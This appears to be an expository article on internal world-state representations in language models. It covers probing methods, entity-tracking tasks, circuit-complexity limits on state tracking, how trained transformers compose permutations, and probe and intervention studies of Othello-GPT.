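# Internal world-state representations in language models across multi-step tasks

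## What an internal world state is and how a probe reads it

An internal world-state representation is a record, in a language model's activations, of the current state of the situation a text describes. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and its activations are the numbers it computes to make each prediction. Recipes, chess games, computer programs and plans for stacking blocks all describe situations that change as the text goes on. A model that continues such a text correctly could keep a running record of the situation and revise it at each step, or it could keep no record and reconstruct what it needs from the earlier text. Both methods can produce the same output, so researchers examine the activations, mostly with probes, which are small classifiers they train to read a fact from the activations.

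### Three boxes, three objects, four operations

Suppose a model reads that the apple is in Box 1, the key is in Box 2, Box 3 is empty and the coin is outside the boxes. Four operations follow.

| Step | Text | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (opening description) | apple | key | – | coin |
| 1 | Remove the key from Box 2. | apple | – | – | key, coin |
| 2 | Move the apple from Box 1 to Box 3. | – | – | apple | key, coin |
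| 3 | Put the coin into Box 3. | – | – | apple, coin | key |
| 4 | Move the apple from Box 3 to Box 2. | – | apple | coin | key |

The text then ends with "Box 2 contains the", and the correct next word is "apple". The opening description doesn't give this answer, because it puts the key in Box 2. The example simplifies a task that Kim and Schuster introduced in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023). *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) describes the usual form as having seven boxes and between one and twelve operations.

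Each row of the table is a world state, the full set of facts that hold at that moment. The rows for steps 1 to 3 are intermediate states, because they come after some of the operations but not all. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) describes states using predicates, which are statements such as "block 1 is on block 2" that are either true or false. A state is one setting of truth values for all the predicates. The box example needs nine predicates, one for each pairing of an object with a box. They allow 512 combinations of truth values, but an object cannot be in two boxes at once, so only 64 are possible states (three objects with four places each).

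Actions in the same scheme have preconditions and effects. "Move the apple from Box 1 to Box 3" is valid only if the apple is in Box 1. The move makes one predicate false and another true, and it leaves the remaining seven unchanged, although the sentence does not mention them.

In the strict sense, a world model is a stored state together with the rules by which actions change it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) requires only that a network represent the current state in some nontrivial way. The paper leaves the effects of actions to later work and focuses on defining "nontrivial". A world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function of the raw input would give the same facts, and as emergent only if no simple function of the output would. It counts as causal if some aspect of the output depends on it. So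 a paper that reports a world model may have shown only that the state can be read out of the network, with no evidence that the network represents how actions change that state.

### Where a network could keep a state

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers, that passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so after any layer the stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. What a layer adds persists unless a later layer removes it, which makes the stream a plausible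 place for a model to keep a record of the world state.

Attention moves information between tokens by reading from one token's stream and writing to another's. In most of these models attention is causal, meaning that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The activations at the full stop after step 2 therefore depend only on the opening description and the first two operations. They cannot reflect the coin's later move to Box 3 or which box the question will be about. If they contain the locations of all three objects, the network computed those locations before it reached the question.

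A model's internal representations can be pictured as a grid, with tokens running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. A state might sit in a single cell, for instance at the end of each sentence, or be spread across several, with the apple's location at the word "apple" and the key's at "key". Andreas (2024), in the talk *Language Models as World Models*, reports something like the second arrangement in small models from around 2019 that had read instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers. The state of a beaker was easiest to read at the words describing that beaker. In those models, the representation of a word could include information from later words, so the first mention of a beaker could carry its final state. In a causal model, a token's representation can only include information from that token and earlier ones, so a researcher has to probe a token late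 enough in the text to include the fact.

### Layer depth, plan depth and look-ahead distance

The word "deep" can mean three different things in this literature. Layer depth is how many layers into the network an activation is. Plan depth is the number of state-changing steps between the start of the task and the point being examined. Look-ahead distance is the number of steps or tokens between that point and the future item a probe must predict.

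For example, the activation at layer 20 at the full stop after step 2 has a layer depth of 20 and a plan depth of 2. A probe that reads the apple's present location from this activation involves no look-ahead, while one that predicts its location after step 4 has a look-ahead distance of two steps. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) measure look-ahead distance in tokens instead. Their probes use the activation at position i to predict the token at position i + k, where k is the look-ahead distance.

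Probing a higher layer doesn't change the position in the plan, but plan depth and look-ahead distance can easily change together. In plans of a fixed length, each step further into the plan is also one step closer to the end. A probe for the final arrangement of the boxes may then improve along the plan while a probe for the current arrangement gets worse, and the phrase "scores change with depth" would describe both results.

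### The probe

A linear probe takes the activation h at layer l and token t and turns it into a probability for each possible value of a fact:

p = softmax(W h + b)

W holds one row of weights for each possible value and b holds one constant for each, and together they give every value a score. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used this formula to compare the layers of image classifiers, and suggested thinking of probes as thermometers that take the temperature in many places at once. Ma and Rui use the same formula on language models a decade later. Training adjusts only W and b, while the network stays frozen.

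Researchers were using probes slightly before the method had that name. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the practice to two studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. He also gives a general formulation of the method, which makes explicit that a probe's score depends on the probe, the probing data, the network and the network's training data. A score is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the same classifier's score on simpler inputs.

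One prediction can be done by hand. The fact is the key's location after step 2, which has four possible values, and the truth is "outside". Suppose that the activation has just three entries, h = (2, 1, −1), and that training has produced these weights:

| Value | Row of W | b | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Box 2 | (1, −1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 |
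| Box 3 | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Outside | (1, 1, −1) | −1 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.81 |

The score for "outside" is 1·2 + 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) − 1 = 3, and the probe correctly outputs "outside" with probability 0.81. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the true value, here −ln 0.81 = 0.21. If the key had still been in Box 2, the loss on this example would have been 2.21. Training computes this loss over many stories and adjusts W and b to reduce the average. The researcher then scores the trained probe on held-out stories, which were not used in training.

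Accuracy, the share of correct outputs, is misleading when one value dominates. After step 2 only one of the nine predicates is true (the apple is in Box 3), so a probe that always outputs "false" is right in eight cases out of nine without having learned anything. The imbalance was greater for Emami and colleagues, who probed for whether an action is valid and found that invalid actions often made up over 90% of the labels. They report F1 instead, which is zero for a probe that always outputs "false". F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's "true" outputs that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

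### What a score measures

The text already contains the whole state, in the sense that anyone who reads the four operations can work out where the apple is, and so could a sufficiently powerful classifier given the raw words. Alain and Bengio use a theorem from information theory to show that no layer can add information about the input, yet their probes did better at higher layers. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probe's error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block of layers. The network had rearranged the information in the picture so that a weighted sum could pick out the answer. A linear probe measures how easily information can be extracted in this way. This is useful for studying world states because if a fact takes four steps of reasoning to extract from the words but only one weighted sum to extract from an activation, the network has already done some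 of the work of extracting it.

The argument holds only while the probe stays simple. A nonlinear probe has one or more hidden layers and can combine the entries of h in ways that a weighted sum cannot, so it finds more, but it may have computed some of that information itself. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) tested probes on activations from a middle layer of the language model Qwen2.5-7B, using stories in which people carry objects between rooms, with the true state labelled after every sentence. A linear probe got the objects' locations right 42.0% of the time. A much more elaborate decoder, which passed information from sentence to sentence and had a built-in rule that carried objects move with their carrier, reached 98.1%. The same kind of decoder reached 98.5% when Liu gave it only the input vectors of the current sentence's words,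 before any layer of the network had processed them. The decoder could therefore track the objects by itself, so its high score on the real activations is not evidence that Qwen tracks them.

Linear probes can misread a world state when their labels don't match how the model encodes it. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) examined a small transformer trained on move lists from the board game Othello, and found that nonlinear probes recovered the board better than linear ones. Linear probes for whether a square is black, white or empty had error rates above 20%, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), while nonlinear probes got as low as 1.7 to 4.6% in the later layers. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained the gap by showing that the network encodes each disc as belonging to the current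 player or to the opponent. Since the players alternate, the same pattern of activation stands for black on one move and white on the next, so a linear probe with fixed weights can't consistently match it to a color. A linear probe reads the board accurately when the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty".

A probe can read a fact from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that fact. In most of the models that Ma and Rui tested on rhyming couplets, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break, yet overwriting the activation there hardly changed which rhyme the model produced. A low probe score also doesn't prove that the fact is absent, because the probe may have the wrong form, use the wrong labels or read the wrong token.

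### Three accounts of a right answer

A model that completes "Box 2 contains the" with "apple" may have tracked the box's contents step by step, retrieved them only when they were needed, or relied on a surface shortcut.

Incremental tracking means the model stores a state and updates it as it reads each step. Andreas takes this idea from dynamic semantics, a tradition in linguistics and philosophy that treats a sentence as an instruction for updating a description of the world. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive a testable prediction from it. If a model tracks state incrementally, some fixed-length vector, such as the residual stream at the last token, should encode the contents of every box, whichever box the question is about.

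In on-demand retrieval, the model stores no running state and gathers the relevant facts only when a question requires them. A probe should therefore find no full state halfway through the task, before any question has been asked. Tang and colleagues test whether the model keeps a running state or retrieves on demand by applying different sets of linear probes at the last word of the question. Global probes predict which box each object is in, while local probes predict only whether an object is in the box that the question names. If the local probes succeeded and the global ones failed, that would favour retrieval. They also use mention probes, which detect whether the text has named an object at all, to check that basic information about the objects can be read.

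A model can sometimes answer correctly by using surface shortcuts, without tracking any state. The simplest is to copy a box's initial contents, which *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* points out is correct whenever no operation has affected that box. In the beaker stories that Andreas describes, assuming that nothing ever changes was right 63% of the time, compared with about 75% for the probe. A slightly better shortcut than copying is to match each object with the last box mentioned alongside it.

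The apple is a poor test for a probe at the full stop after step 2. That sentence contains both "apple" and "Box 3", so a probe might pair them up even if the model stored no state. The key is a better test because step 2 does not mention it and it is no longer in the last place the text gave for it.

| Account | Key, after step 2 | Apple, after step 2 | At the last word of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
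| Incremental tracking | outside (right) | Box 3 (right) | contents of every box readable |
| On-demand retrieval | no better than a guess | perhaps Box 3, from the sentence just read | contents of Box 2 readable, the others not |
| Copying the opening description | Box 2 (wrong) | Box 1 (wrong) | key in Box 2 (wrong) |
| Last box named with the object | Box 2 (wrong) | Box 3 (right) | apple and key both in Box 2 (half right) |

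A real model may not fit just one row. Li and colleagues think many networks may combine a world model with assorted heuristics. If so, a probe would do well on some facts and badly on others within the same story.

The accounts also have different implications for longer plans. If the model tracks state incrementally, a probe's score should hold steady as plan depth grows, provided the updates are accurate, and a decline would suggest that errors are accumulating. If the model only copies the opening description, the score falls because fewer objects remain where they started. In the box example, all three objects are in their starting places at step 0, two after step 1, one after step 2 and none from step 3 on. The score of a probe that had picked up only the opening description would fall at the same rate, even though the model had never tracked the state.

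## What theory says about tracking state in a fixed number of layers

A model that tracks state incrementally has to finish one update before it can start the next, and in a transformer each update needs a later layer than the one before. This is because an activation at any layer depends only on activations from the layer below. If the state after step 4 first exists at layer 4, the network can't combine it with step 5 until layer 5. Pythia-160M, a small open language model, has 12 layers, so at one update per layer it could track state for only about a dozen steps. The number of layers is fixed before training, so a plan can have more steps than the model has layers.

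A network may still compute the final state without computing every intermediate state. Whether it can do this for plans of any length depends on the kind of updates in the plan.

### Eight rearrangements of five objects

The standard hard case is tracking a row of objects as someone keeps rearranging them. Each rearrangement is a permutation, and composing two permutations means finding the single permutation that has the same effect as applying both in order. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group called S5. The S5 word problem is to compose a sequence of these permutations, of any length, into one. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the everyday example of working out where ball 5 ends up after a long list of instructions, each swapping two balls.

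Start with the row 12345 and apply eight swaps, each of which exchanges whatever stands in two places.

| Operation | Places swapped | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 21345 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 23145 |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 23415 |
| 4 | 4 and 5 | 23451 |
| 5 | 1 and 5 | 13452 |
| 6 | 2 and 4 | 15432 |
| 7 | 1 and 3 | 45132 |
| 8 | 3 and 5 | 45231 |

The first row is just the effect of operation 1. Each of the other seven rows takes one composition, which needs the result from the row before it.

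Composition is associative, so the grouping doesn't matter as long as the order stays the same. The eight operations can therefore be combined in adjacent pairs, and then those results can be combined in the same way. The table below gives the net effect of each group, written as the row it would produce from 12345.

| Round | Net effects |
|---|---|
| 1 | operations 1–2: 23145; 3–4: 12453; 5–6: 54321; 7–8: 32541 |
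| 2 | operations 1–4: 23451; 5–8: 34125 |
| 3 | operations 1–8: 45231 |

In the last round, 34125 moves the object in third place to first, the fourth to second, the first to third and the second to fourth, and leaves the fifth where it is. Applying that to 23451 gives 45231, the same answer as before. This still takes seven compositions, but the four in the first round can happen at the same time, as can the two in the second. Composing a hundred operations one at a time would take 99 steps, but composing them in pairs would take only seven rounds, since seven doublings reach 128.

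The row 34125 is the combined effect of the last four swaps, whatever the row looked like before them. It isn't a world state, and it never occurred in the first table. A network that combined swaps in pairs would hold many such partial effects in its middle layers, and a probe trained to find the current arrangement would miss them.

### TC0, NC1 and the conjecture between them

Seven rounds is few for a hundred operations, but the number still grows with the length of the plan. To study whether a cleverer method could use a constant number of layers, complexity theorists analyze circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates in the longest chain that has to act one after another.

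TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows polynomially with the input length. These circuits can use threshold gates, which switch on when at least a set number of their inputs are on, so they can count. NC1 allows only gates with two inputs but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length, as it does in pairwise composition. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, but most theorists believe that some problems in NC1 are not in TC0.

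Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. Barrington had shown in the 1980s that the S5 word problem, which involves composing permutations of five objects, is complete for NC1, meaning that every other problem in NC1 can be converted into it. If the S5 word problem were in TC0, all of NC1 would be too. So no transformer of fixed depth can solve the S5 word problem at every length unless TC0 and NC1 are equal, which no one has ruled out.

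Nobody has proved that they differ. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) still assumes it. That same month, Anthropic released a machine-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP. But as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, and the proof brings no technique for separating the traditional classes.

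The result also depends on how the theorist models a transformer. The proof allows each number in the network about log n bits for an input of length n, which is more than real hardware offers on very long inputs. Merrill and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a transformer with a fixed number of bits cannot spread its attention evenly over a long text. The proof also assumes that depth stays constant as the input grows and that the network answers in one pass. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists several more choices that change the outcome, including positional encodings and the type of attention. For example, a model in which each token attends to exactly one earlier position cannot determine whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, but this particular obstacle disappears if attention can average over several positions.

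Recurrent models do not necessarily escape this limit. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba pass a vector called the state from token to token, and their designers hoped that this would make them better at sequential problems. Merrill and colleagues prove that these models also stay within TC0, because their updates are simple enough for a shallow circuit to compute all at once. In the accompanying experiments, a traditional recurrent network learned to compose permutations with one layer, while neither state-space models nor transformers learned to do so with a fixed number of layers.

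### Updates that allow a shortcut

Many state-tracking problems are much easier than S5. For example, the final state of a light switch after a list of flips can be found by checking whether the number of flips is odd, without following the switch through the list. Permutations of three objects also allow a less obvious constant-depth method, which combines the parity of the swaps with a count, modulo three, of the rotations. Five is the smallest number of objects for which no such decomposition exists.

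*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) generalized this idea to finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited set of states and a rule for moving between them, and it normally takes T steps to read T symbols. A shortcut replaces those steps with a single pass through far fewer than T parallel layers. For some automata, the number of layers need not depend on T. The study also found that transformers learn such shortcuts through ordinary training, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a transformer has simulated the automaton step by step.

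Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that any finite system of updates can be broken into a few kinds of building block. Their theorem can be used to identify which automata allow the shallowest shortcuts. The 2026 hierarchy uses it to sort state tracking into four levels. The right-hand column shows what each level means in the box example.

| Level | Update in a program | With boxes and objects |
|---|---|---|
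| r-trivial | set a constant once | an object goes into a box and stays there |
| aperiodic | overwrite with a stated value | "move the apple to Box 3" |
| soluble | change relative to the old value | "move the apple one box along", going round in a circle |
| general finite | copy or swap between variables | "swap the contents of Boxes 1 and 2" |

The box task in its simple form is therefore not hard in this sense. Every operation names an object and its destination, so only the last operation that mentions the apple determines where it is. For chess, the difficulty may depend on the notation. Merrill and colleagues prove that tracking the board is as hard as S5 when each move gives only the square a piece leaves and the square it enters, because the reader then has to know which piece was on the starting square. They add that standard notation, which also names the piece, may make the task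 easier.

For the upper levels, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves a theorem about an idealised transformer with log n bits of precision, in which each token attends equally to all the positions that tie for the highest score. If TC0 and NC1 differ, such transformers can solve exactly the soluble problems. The proof uses small modules, with one layer for an overwritable value and eight for a counter that wraps round at a prime number, stacked according to the Krohn–Rhodes theorem. The total number of layers depends on the rules of the world, not on the length of the story. It is not known whether ordinary softmax attention reaches the same level at that precision. With fixed precision, under most ways of modelling the arithmetic, it can track at most values that a program writes once.

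The same work introduces StateBench, a benchmark with problems at all four levels, and trains 275-million-parameter models on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments. Transformers learned the two lowest levels at these lengths, but their accuracy fell on longer sequences. The drop came immediately beyond the training length without positional encodings, and at roughly ten times that length with rotary encodings. Transformers didn't fully learn the general level even at the training lengths. Limited depth probably doesn't explain that failure, since composing 256 assignments in pairs takes only eight rounds.

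Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent architecture, generalised perfectly on the three lower levels, even in a variant that an earlier theorem had apparently ruled out for soluble problems. The theorem may not apply to working models because it assumed exact arithmetic, while real computers round numbers. The new work proves that rounding can let the network track whether a count is odd or even.

Large commercial models show the same ordering. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models did well on the two lower StateBench levels but dropped to chance on the two upper levels as inputs grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

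### What trained transformers do with permutations

None of these theorems identifies the method a trained network uses. To find it, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, generated a million sequences of 100 permutations, for three objects and for five, and fine-tuned Pythia and GPT-2 models to output the correct arrangement after every permutation. They then compared the models' activations with four candidate algorithms.

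The sequential algorithm performs one composition per layer. The parallel algorithm uses a constant-depth shortcut that exists for three objects but, if the conjecture holds, not for five. In the associative algorithm, each token's activation covers a stretch of operations that doubles in length at every layer. The activation at the eighth operation would hold operation 8 alone at the bottom, then the net effect of operations 7–8, 5–8 and 1–8 at successive layers. The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then uses the doubling method to find the correct one among those left.

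For a sequence of length T, each algorithm should produce a different curve when a researcher trains two linear probes at each layer l, one to read the current arrangement and the other to read its parity.

| Algorithm | Share of arrangements readable at layer l | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | l/T | rises with the arrangement, or stays unreadable |
| Parallel | all, after a fixed number of layers | all, after a fixed number of layers |
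| Associative | 2^l/T | rises with the arrangement, or stays unreadable |
| Parity-associative | 2^l/T | all, within the early layers |

For sequences of 100, a probe at layer 5 should recover about 5% of the arrangements in a sequential model and 32% in an associative one. At layer 6, it should recover about 6% and 64%. The measured accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth in all the models. Li and colleagues found no sign of the sequential algorithm or of the fully parallel one, even for three objects, where a parallel solution exists.

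The parity probe distinguished the two remaining methods. In some models, parity was readable in the early layers, well before the arrangement was. Three objects have six possible arrangements, three of each parity, and at about the second layer of these models the arrangement probe gave the right answer a probability of one third, as expected if the network had computed only parity by then. In other models, parity was readable only at the last layer or not at all, even though these models output the full arrangement correctly. Since the arrangement determines the parity, this is a clear case of a linear probe missing information that the network has.

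Interventions supported the probe results. The researchers changed the first permutation in a sequence, then copied in activations from the original run for a growing stretch of tokens at one layer, and recorded when the original answer came back. The stretch they had to restore grew exponentially with the height of the layer. Every model whose probes showed the associative pattern also showed it under these interventions. Li and colleagues caution that any model using the algorithm must show these patterns, but a model could show them and do something more complicated.

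Which of the two algorithms a model learned depended partly on chance, since models that differed only in the order of their training data could end up with different ones. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm, while those without pretraining tended to learn the parity version. GPT-2 models split about evenly. Associative and parity models were both essentially perfect up to some length near that of the training data and then failed abruptly, but the associative models generally got further. Beyond a certain length, the parity models still got the parity right but the arrangement wrong. When the researchers lengthened the training sequences in stages, associative models trained on 25 operations could progress to 50, but parity models could not.

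If a transformer ran out of layers, the length at which it failed should depend on its depth and not on its training data, so an abrupt failure near the training length seems to have another cause. Studies also disagree about whether transformers learn one method that works for all lengths. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers composing permutations of five objects learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length. The disagreement may arise because its task requires only the final composition, while the models of Li and colleagues received the correct arrangement after every operation. The StateBench transformers also saw only the final state, and they did not master the hardest level. Supervision at each step may make a single reusable algorithm learnable, but none of these studies varied that factor alone.

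### Why writing the steps down helps

The limits above apply to a single pass. When a model writes out a chain of thought, each token it produces becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a state that took every layer to compute is then available as text at the first layer.

In the example of the eight swaps, a model that has just written "23451" only needs to find the fifth operation, exchange the first and last digits and write "13452". This takes the same small number of layers at step 5 as at step 500. Because the model writes down each state, the number of operations it can perform in sequence grows with the length of the text, so a fixed-depth network can track any finite set of states for as long as it has room to write. However, this uses more tokens, and one wrongly written state will corrupt all the later ones. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*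 argues that networks that mix attention with a recurrent component can get by with less writing than standard transformers, although its positive result relies on a restricted form of attention.

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) traced the state a transformer tracks during chain-of-thought reasoning mainly to neurons in the late layers, in the parts that process each token separately. Each state had its own set of neurons, which identified it with nearly 100% accuracy. The researchers take this as evidence of an automaton inside the network.

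It is good evidence of a mechanism, but weaker evidence about hidden state than the figure suggests. If the next token is the name of the state, any model about to write it correctly must represent the state in its last layers. A state that the output gives directly is not emergent in the sense of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. When a model writes its states, a probe can also succeed by reading the last state from the input text.

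### At which layer a probe should find the state

The impossibility theorems rule out a single network that is right on every sequence of every length, but they don't rule out success at any particular length, so they have almost no bearing on the short plans that researchers mostly probe. With one round of composition per layer, 12 layers would be enough for 4,096 operations. The box task has at most twelve operations and would need only four rounds even if its updates were as hard as those of S5. The boundary between TC0 and NC1 therefore doesn't explain why a model fails on a plan of ten steps. The model may have learned a poor method, or a good one that fails outside its training data. The theorems are also about worst cases, whereas in an ordinary story most operations don't affect the fact in question. Even when some setting of the weights provably solves a problem, training may not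 find it, as the StateBench transformers showed.

Theory is more useful for deciding where to put a probe. The table gives the lowest layer at which the current state could be readable, assuming one composition takes one layer. Real networks may need several layers per composition.

| Operations so far | One at a time | In pairs | Constant-depth shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | some fixed layer |
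| 8 | 7 | 3 | the same layer |
| 16 | 15 | 4 | the same layer |
| 100 | 99 | 7 | the same layer |

In a 12-layer network, the first method would leave no readable state at any layer by the sixteenth operation. With the second, the state moves up one layer each time the plan doubles in length. If a model writes its states out, the state should stay at the same layer however long the plan is, as in the last column. On-demand retrieval has no column because no layer should hold a complete state before the question arrives.

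A probe at one layer can therefore mislead. Suppose a model composes operations in pairs and a researcher probes only layer 3. The probe will do well for the first eight operations and then get steadily worse, as if the model were losing track, even though the correct state is present one or two layers higher. To distinguish this from a real loss of state, the researcher has to train probes at every layer for each plan depth and check whether the best score falls or only moves to a higher layer.

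## Models trained from scratch on games and street maps

Small models trained from scratch offer a clean test of whether a network learns to track state. Researchers train the network only on lists of moves, then probe its activations for a board or a location that the lists never describe. A short program can compute the true state after every move, so the probe's labels are exact. Because the network was trained only on moves, it can't have picked up a description of the board from a rulebook or a commentary.

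### A board that the move list never shows

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and every trapped disc changes colour. A list of moves names each square at most once, when a disc is placed there. The disc may then change colour many times, but the list doesn't record these changes.

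*Emergent World Representations* trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, separately on about 140,000 Othello games by championship players and on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. After training on the synthetic games, the network's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% after the championship games and 93.29% before any training. To check for memorisation, the researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the game tree, and trained a new network on the rest. Its top choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time on ordinary test games.

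The researchers then trained a separate probe at each layer to classify every square as black, white or empty. The table gives the probes' error rates in percent.

| Layer | Untrained, nonlinear | Championship, nonlinear | Synthetic, linear | Synthetic, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 21.9 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 20.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 20.4 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 20.6 | 3.4 |
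| 5 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 21.1 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 21.6 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 22.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 23.1 | 4.6 |

On the synthetic games, the nonlinear probe improved up to layer 7 and got worse at layer 8, presumably because the last layer has to produce a move and no longer needs the whole board. The linear probe barely beat one on an untrained network because of the labels it used, as the first section explained. When *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe's accuracy rose from 90.9% at the lowest layer to 99.6% near the top. Guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game was right 61.8% of the time.

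Part of that score is easy to get because a square is empty if its name hasn't appeared in the list of moves. After the first layer's attention step, a probe could already distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Determining the colour of a disc takes more layers. The network also encodes which discs the latest move flipped, with an F1 of up to about 97%. A person could use that information to update a board move by move, but an eight-layer network can't make 60 updates in a row, so it must compute the board in some other way.

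### Flipping a disc inside the network

*Emergent World Representations* also tested whether the network uses this board, by changing the activations so that the probe reported a different one and checking whether the predicted moves changed to match. Suppose that E6 holds a white disc. The probe stays fixed, and the researchers adjust the activation x in small steps that make the probe's output closer to a board B′ on which E6 is black and everything else is the same:

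x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L is the probe's loss when B′ is the target, and α sets the size of the step. They edited only the latest token's activations, starting at the fourth layer, and had to repeat the edit at each higher layer because those layers still draw on the unedited activations of earlier tokens. In one case the paper illustrates, the original colour came back one layer after the first edit, but the change held after further edits.

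The score compares the network's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the edited board, and counts the illegal moves included and the legal moves omitted. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more convincing because the network could not have relied on a similar game from its training data.

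Linear probes make the edit much simpler. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* added a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at every layer and averaged 0.10 errors. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc averaged 0.02. Othello-GPT therefore has an internal state that is not given in the input, can be read with a weighted sum, and causally affects the output.

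### Late moves and local rules

The board becomes harder to read towards the end of the game. The same study recorded the first layer at which the probe got all 64 squares right and the first layer at which the network had all the legal moves right. Early in the game, the full board was correct at an earlier layer than the legal moves. From about move 30 this order was sometimes reversed, increasingly often as the game went on. Few empty squares remain in the endgame and most of them are legal moves, so a rough rule about which squares are empty and what surrounds them may be enough. The study doesn't establish whether having a simpler method causes the network to stop working out the full board or results from its inability to do so. The network still uses the board to some extent, since editing a disc in its internal representation after move 30 cut the errors from 1.988 to 0.112.

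The output also gets slightly worse as the game goes on. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability the network assigns to illegal moves rises with the move number, to 7.1% at move 58. The 0.01% above is much lower because it counts only the network's top choice. Unfamiliarity with late positions is an unlikely cause, since the training games also ran to the end.

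Probe accuracy varies with how many moves a square has spent in its current state, as well as with move number. In an appendix to *Emergent World Representations*, nonlinear probes of moderate size did best on squares that had held their state for some time. They did worse just after a change and after a very long time, which the paper interprets as delayed updating followed by forgetting.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) argues that Othello-GPT works out the board by combining many rules that each apply to a few squares, rather than by following a general procedure. For example, one neuron in the second layer becomes active when a disc has just landed on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule applies only to that part of the board, and it is sometimes wrong because the neuron responds regardless of who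 owns the discs on B4 and C4. When it is wrong, the right colours appear only in later layers. The model seems to work out legal moves from the board in a similar way. For about three quarters of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal, the researchers found a neuron that almost perfectly detects a small group of such patterns. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reached a compatible result by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. According to Cao and colleagues, the neurons it found for the trapping rule are concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

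This objection is about how the network computes the board. The evidence that the board is represented still stands, because the local rules write to the same directions that the probes read and the interventions edit. But the objection does count against a world model in the strict sense, which must include the rules by which actions change the state. Othello-GPT seems to have hundreds of fragments of the single disc-flipping rule that a human player knows. A reply in the discussion beneath *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggests that this may be close to the best a transformer of this size can do. That is plausible given the limits described in the previous section, since a layer can't use the board it computes for move 20 when it computes the board for move 21. Li and colleagues cite Othello-GPT as an example of a network that mixes a world model with heuristics.

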